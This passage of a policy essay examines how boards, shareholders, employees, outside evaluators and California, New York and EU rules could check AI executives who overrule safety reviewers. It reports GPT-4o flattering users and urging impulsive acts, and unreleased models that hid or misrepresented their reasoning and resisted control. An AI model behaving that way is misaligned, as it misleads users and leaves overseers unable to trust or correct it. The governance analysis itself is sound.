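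In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks people should be glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but should also be clear that it has not kept Altman's promise. Both points seem right. The fired OpenAI researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. The first fear has not come true, since METR is one of the four organisations in the new programme, but the second looks more reasonable.

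A harsher criticism is that outside reviewers who work in the company's offices are not really outsiders. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. He thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

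Gyges is right about authority, since neither programme lets an evaluator stop a release. But METR has publicly criticised Anthropic. Its May review (METR, 2026) found that part of an Anthropic Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. METR then reviewed the changes Anthropic planned to make. An employee could have made the same criticism in an internal comment, but the public might never have seen it.

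Outside evaluators still have something to lose. Transluce and OpenAI plan to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. OpenAI may therefore be deciding how much access to offer while Transluce is finishing its first report. Transluce can survive being refused access more easily than an employee can survive losing her job, so its *c* is lower, but not zero. A company could reduce it further by agreeing to several years of access at the start and letting only the board end the contract.

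## To whom the overruling executive answers

An outside evaluator can publish a warning, but somebody else has to act on it. In Canada that job falls to voters, although they have mostly re-elected governments that used the notwithstanding clause. A chief executive who overrules a safety reviewer faces no election, but she may have to answer to directors, shareholders, employees, regulators, judges or the public. She is safest when nobody who could punish her knows about the override.

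### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The board has the most direct power over a chief executive because it can dismiss her. On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples.

Altman was back within five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Many of them had money at stake because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Three of the four directors who had voted against Altman lost their seats.

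WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI, concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, though his conduct had not required his removal. It also found that they had acted because of a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety. The episode is therefore only indirect evidence of what would happen if a board dismissed a chief executive for overruling a safety reviewer.

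The directors' silence hurt them because employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details. If a chief executive had overruled a written finding to release a dangerous model, the board could publish both the finding and her signed declaration. But that might not persuade 700 employees with shares to sell.

A board can also stop a single release, which puts far less at risk than dismissing the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has this power, but can use it only if it learns of the problem. Company leadership briefs the committee on the safety tests for major releases, so its main source is the people whose decisions it oversees. OpenAI also promised the committee regular contact with the safety and security teams, which gives it a chance to hear a different account. Earlier directors knew less. Helen Toner, who voted to dismiss Altman,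 said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works mainly through the board. Under the plan Anthropic described in 2023, the trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, would gain the power to elect a majority of the directors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Replacing directors takes time, so the Trust is better able to punish repeated bad overrides than to prevent the first one.

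### Shareholders and courts

In September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* described both companies as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably risky. Anthropic went public that November. Its shareholders can sell their shares or vote against directors, but they will hear of an override only if the company announces it, a journalist finds out, or its lawyers think investors need to know. They also share the company's skewed incentive, because they can lose no more than they invested.

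Shareholders of companies incorporated in Delaware, as OpenAI and Anthropic are, can also sue directors for ignoring serious dangers. In 2015 three people died after eating Blue Bell Creameries ice cream that contained listeria. According to a shareholder's complaint, the company's tests had repeatedly found the bacteria, but the board had no system for hearing about food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead in 2019. In 2021 Boeing's directors settled a similar suit over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

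These cases give directors a good reason to ask for their reviewers' objections but less reason to act on them, because the courts mainly ask whether directors had a working way to learn of danger and whether they ignored what they learned. A board that reads an override declaration, discusses it and lets the release go ahead has probably met that standard.

Courts are much better at getting the facts. Murati testified about the nearly skipped review of an OpenAI model only because Elon Musk had sued the company, and by then more than two years had passed. People injured by a model could also demand the reviewer's finding, but their lawsuit would start after the injury.

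### The update that "felt" slightly off

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of what went wrong.

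On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It explains that the company had started rewarding the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Because people tend to like being agreed with, this reward probably weakened the training that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style.

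OpenAI considered holding the update back but launched it because users in the trial had liked it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The testers had no power to block the launch. OpenAI's safety tests could stop a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company therefore rejected advice rather than overriding a block. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to overrule the human testers on the basis of automated tests and user trials (A/B tests). OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking future launches, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

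OpenAI deserves credit for publishing its testers' doubts and calling its own decision wrong. But it had not planned to announce the update, which it expected to be subtle, and its account doesn't name who made the decision. It published that account after millions of people had been able to see the fault in their own conversations. Ordinary users would not have noticed if OpenAI had instead released a model with a weak filter against biological misuse.

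### Eight advisers and an adult mode

In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. Hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced a council of outside researchers to advise it on users' mental health, with no power to block its decisions. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council's role as advising and asking questions, and adds that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make".

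OpenAI briefed the council on the planned adult mode in January 2026. All eight members opposed it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access the mode. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead anyway, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

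The worry about minors had a concrete basis, because at one point OpenAI's age-estimation system classified about 12% of them as adults. With around 100 million under-age users a week, that error rate could have let in up to 12 million of them. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed as well as others in the industry and that none could be foolproof.

OpenAI had already postponed adult mode at the start of March, before the Journal's report appeared, so press coverage doesn't fully explain why the launch stopped. That postponement was partly due to internal concerns and technical problems. On 26 March the company put adult mode on hold indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes this to pushback from those three groups. OpenAI was also dropping projects it considered peripheral, according to *OpenAI shelves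 plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). The publicity may have contributed to the decision, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026), a Brazilian newspaper article, reported in September that adult mode still had no launch date. OpenAI appears not to have launched it or set a date by early December.

OpenAI is more forthcoming when it decides to be careful. In September it confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). If a company announces its decisions not to release models but leaves the press to find the advice it rejected, its public record will make it look more cautious than it is.

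### What employees know

Employees usually hear about a dispute first. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. The models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and some had hidden or misrepresented their reasoning. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

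OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

This is alarming, but it would not help anyone judge a particular decision, because it leaves out which models the staff feared, whether a reviewer had objected to releasing one, and whether an executive had overruled the objection. The sources were anonymous, so nobody could question them. Anthropic's new shareholders read about the dispute at the same time as everyone else.

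Employees who resign can speak more freely. An Anthropic researcher who left in September warned that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026). He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. But someone who leaves can no longer see later safety findings, and the company loses a person who might have objected.

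Employees are probably the strongest check a company has, if enough of them act together. But OpenAI's staff used that power to bring a chief executive back, and 700 people seem unlikely to risk their jobs and shares over a reviewer's finding they haven't read. Sending every override declaration to all staff with the necessary clearance would at least let them decide whether to act.

Mills also reports that people at both companies have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. If they did, an override rule that covers only releases would miss the most dangerous decisions. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were already heavily using an unreleased system called Model 2 for coding and generating data, and that it had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Mills,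 "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The model rule should therefore treat extensive internal use as a release.

### What the law makes a developer disclose

*California SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely resembles it and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI. Signing the code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the EU's AI Act.

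| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Same | Signatories publish a summary where this helps to assess or reduce risk |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
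| False statements | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Same | The AI Act allows fines for misleading answers to official requests |
| Whistleblowers | Protects safety staff who report grave dangers or breaches | No protection in the Act | Lists non-retaliation among the signs of a healthy risk culture |
| Must a developer disclose that it overruled a reviewer? | No | No | Not expressly, but officials can ask about key decisions |

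The two state laws come closest to requiring disclosure when they require large developers to publish, with each new model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. A strict reader could argue that those results include a reviewer's adverse finding. But neither law mentions internal reviewers, and a company could reply that "results" means only its final conclusions.

The ban on misleading statements might cover half-truths. Suppose a company announces that its safety reviewers examined a model carefully, but omits that they opposed its release. A prosecutor could fairly call that misleading, although both laws excuse statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. A company that doesn't mention its reviewers seems not to violate the ban.

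Europe's code requires more disclosure, but in private. Signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and be ready to show the EU's AI Office how they followed the code. They also send the office a report on each model, which is supposed to explain how they decided to go ahead. An official would have to think to ask whether any reviewer had objected, but should then get a truthful answer.

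These laws would probably not have applied to either of the two OpenAI cases. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a largely unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control. A chatbot that makes lonely people dependent on it doesn't meet this definition. The European rules are somewhat broader, and the framework OpenAI wrote to meet them covers harmful manipulation.

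California law protects a reviewer who blocks a release more than the companies' own policies do. It forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, whether to their own managers or to the attorney general. A written block could therefore count as a protected report. If the company punished the reviewer and she showed that her report had contributed to the punishment, the company would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished her anyway.

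The protection has gaps. A reviewer who thinks a filter falls somewhat short of the standard may not have grounds to claim a substantial danger. This section of the law also does not protect a reviewer who tells a journalist. New York dropped whistleblower protection from the final version of its Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

A company could use these laws to make its own promises more credible. Both states can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework, so if a developer put the model rule in its framework, hiding an override would become a violation. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation, while in New York it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. These fines are small compared with the $300 million earned by the release in the invented example. The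 company could also amend the framework, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. Still, an executive may be more reluctant to hide an override if doing so would break the law as well as a company promise.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore SB 53 (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its operators or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not seem to have put them in place.

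OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It said a model needs those safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. The company acknowledged that its framework was "ambiguous" about this and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Its tests had found no such autonomy, and its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on substitute measures. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the highest scores in the world on tests of working independently.

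Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous. OpenAI could have amended the wording before the release even if its reading was correct. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Only that office can sue for the penalties, so the public may never get a ruling on who was right unless the office acts.

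By OpenAI's account, then, nobody overruled a reviewer here. The Midas Project could bring its complaint because it could compare two public documents, the framework and the safety report. If an executive had privately rejected a reviewer's recommendation, the group would have had no public evidence of it.

OpenAI mentioned the group's opinion when that opinion supported the release. If the company routinely reported the group's opinion, people would notice an omission. But its posts about the pauses of summer 2026 didn't mention the group, so outsiders can infer very little from its silence on any one release.

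### Telling a regulator in confidence

Companies have some good reasons not to publish everything about an override. If a company announces that its filter against biological misuse failed a test, it tells attackers which safeguard is weak. Test results may show rivals what an unreleased model can do. And the company's lawyers will not want the chief executive to sign a document accepting that a model is dangerous, since plaintiffs could use it as evidence in a lawsuit.

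Security is the most serious of these reasons, but it mostly applies to details, and often only until engineers fix the fault. Both states already let developers redact what they publish to protect security or trade secrets. In New York, a developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. The fact that a reviewer objected and the name of the person who overruled her are unlikely to be trade secrets.

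Fear of lawsuits is harder to assess. A chief executive who might have to defend her reasons in court will probably think harder before she signs, which is partly what a declaration is for. A court could usually order the company to produce the reviewer's finding anyway. But the company might respond to the risk of lawsuits by keeping worse records. Reviewers might raise objections by phone, or management might route reviews through lawyers in the hope of keeping them privileged. American aviation law addresses a similar problem by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's official accident reports out of trials for damages. A legislature could protect override declarations in the same way and leave the underlying test results open to the courts.

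A confidential notice to a regulator would address most of these concerns. Large developers in California already have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. New York will have a similar channel. Its new office may also consider further reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency, so it could probably require notice of overrides without a new law.

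In the invented power-station case, the office would receive the reviewer's full finding, including the trick that defeated the filter, five working days before the release. It could ask why the company had vetted the firms but not their employees. At renewal it could check the chief executive's forecast against what had happened. It could not stop the release just because it disagreed with her, because neither state law gives the office that power. The European Commission could do more with such a notice, because the AI Act lets it tell a company to restrict or withdraw a model and fine the company for refusing.

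If notices are confidential, the public can't judge how well the regulator responds to them. Publishing an annual count of overrides would help. California's office must publish anonymised reports on safety incidents every year from 2027, and New York's from 2028, so each could include the count in its reports. Because there are so few large developers, journalists would soon contact all of them to ask whose overrides they were, which may be a good thing.

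Developers should also limit confidentiality to cases that need it. The well-being council's warning about adult mode would not have helped an attacker or revealed a trade secret, so OpenAI could have published it in January.
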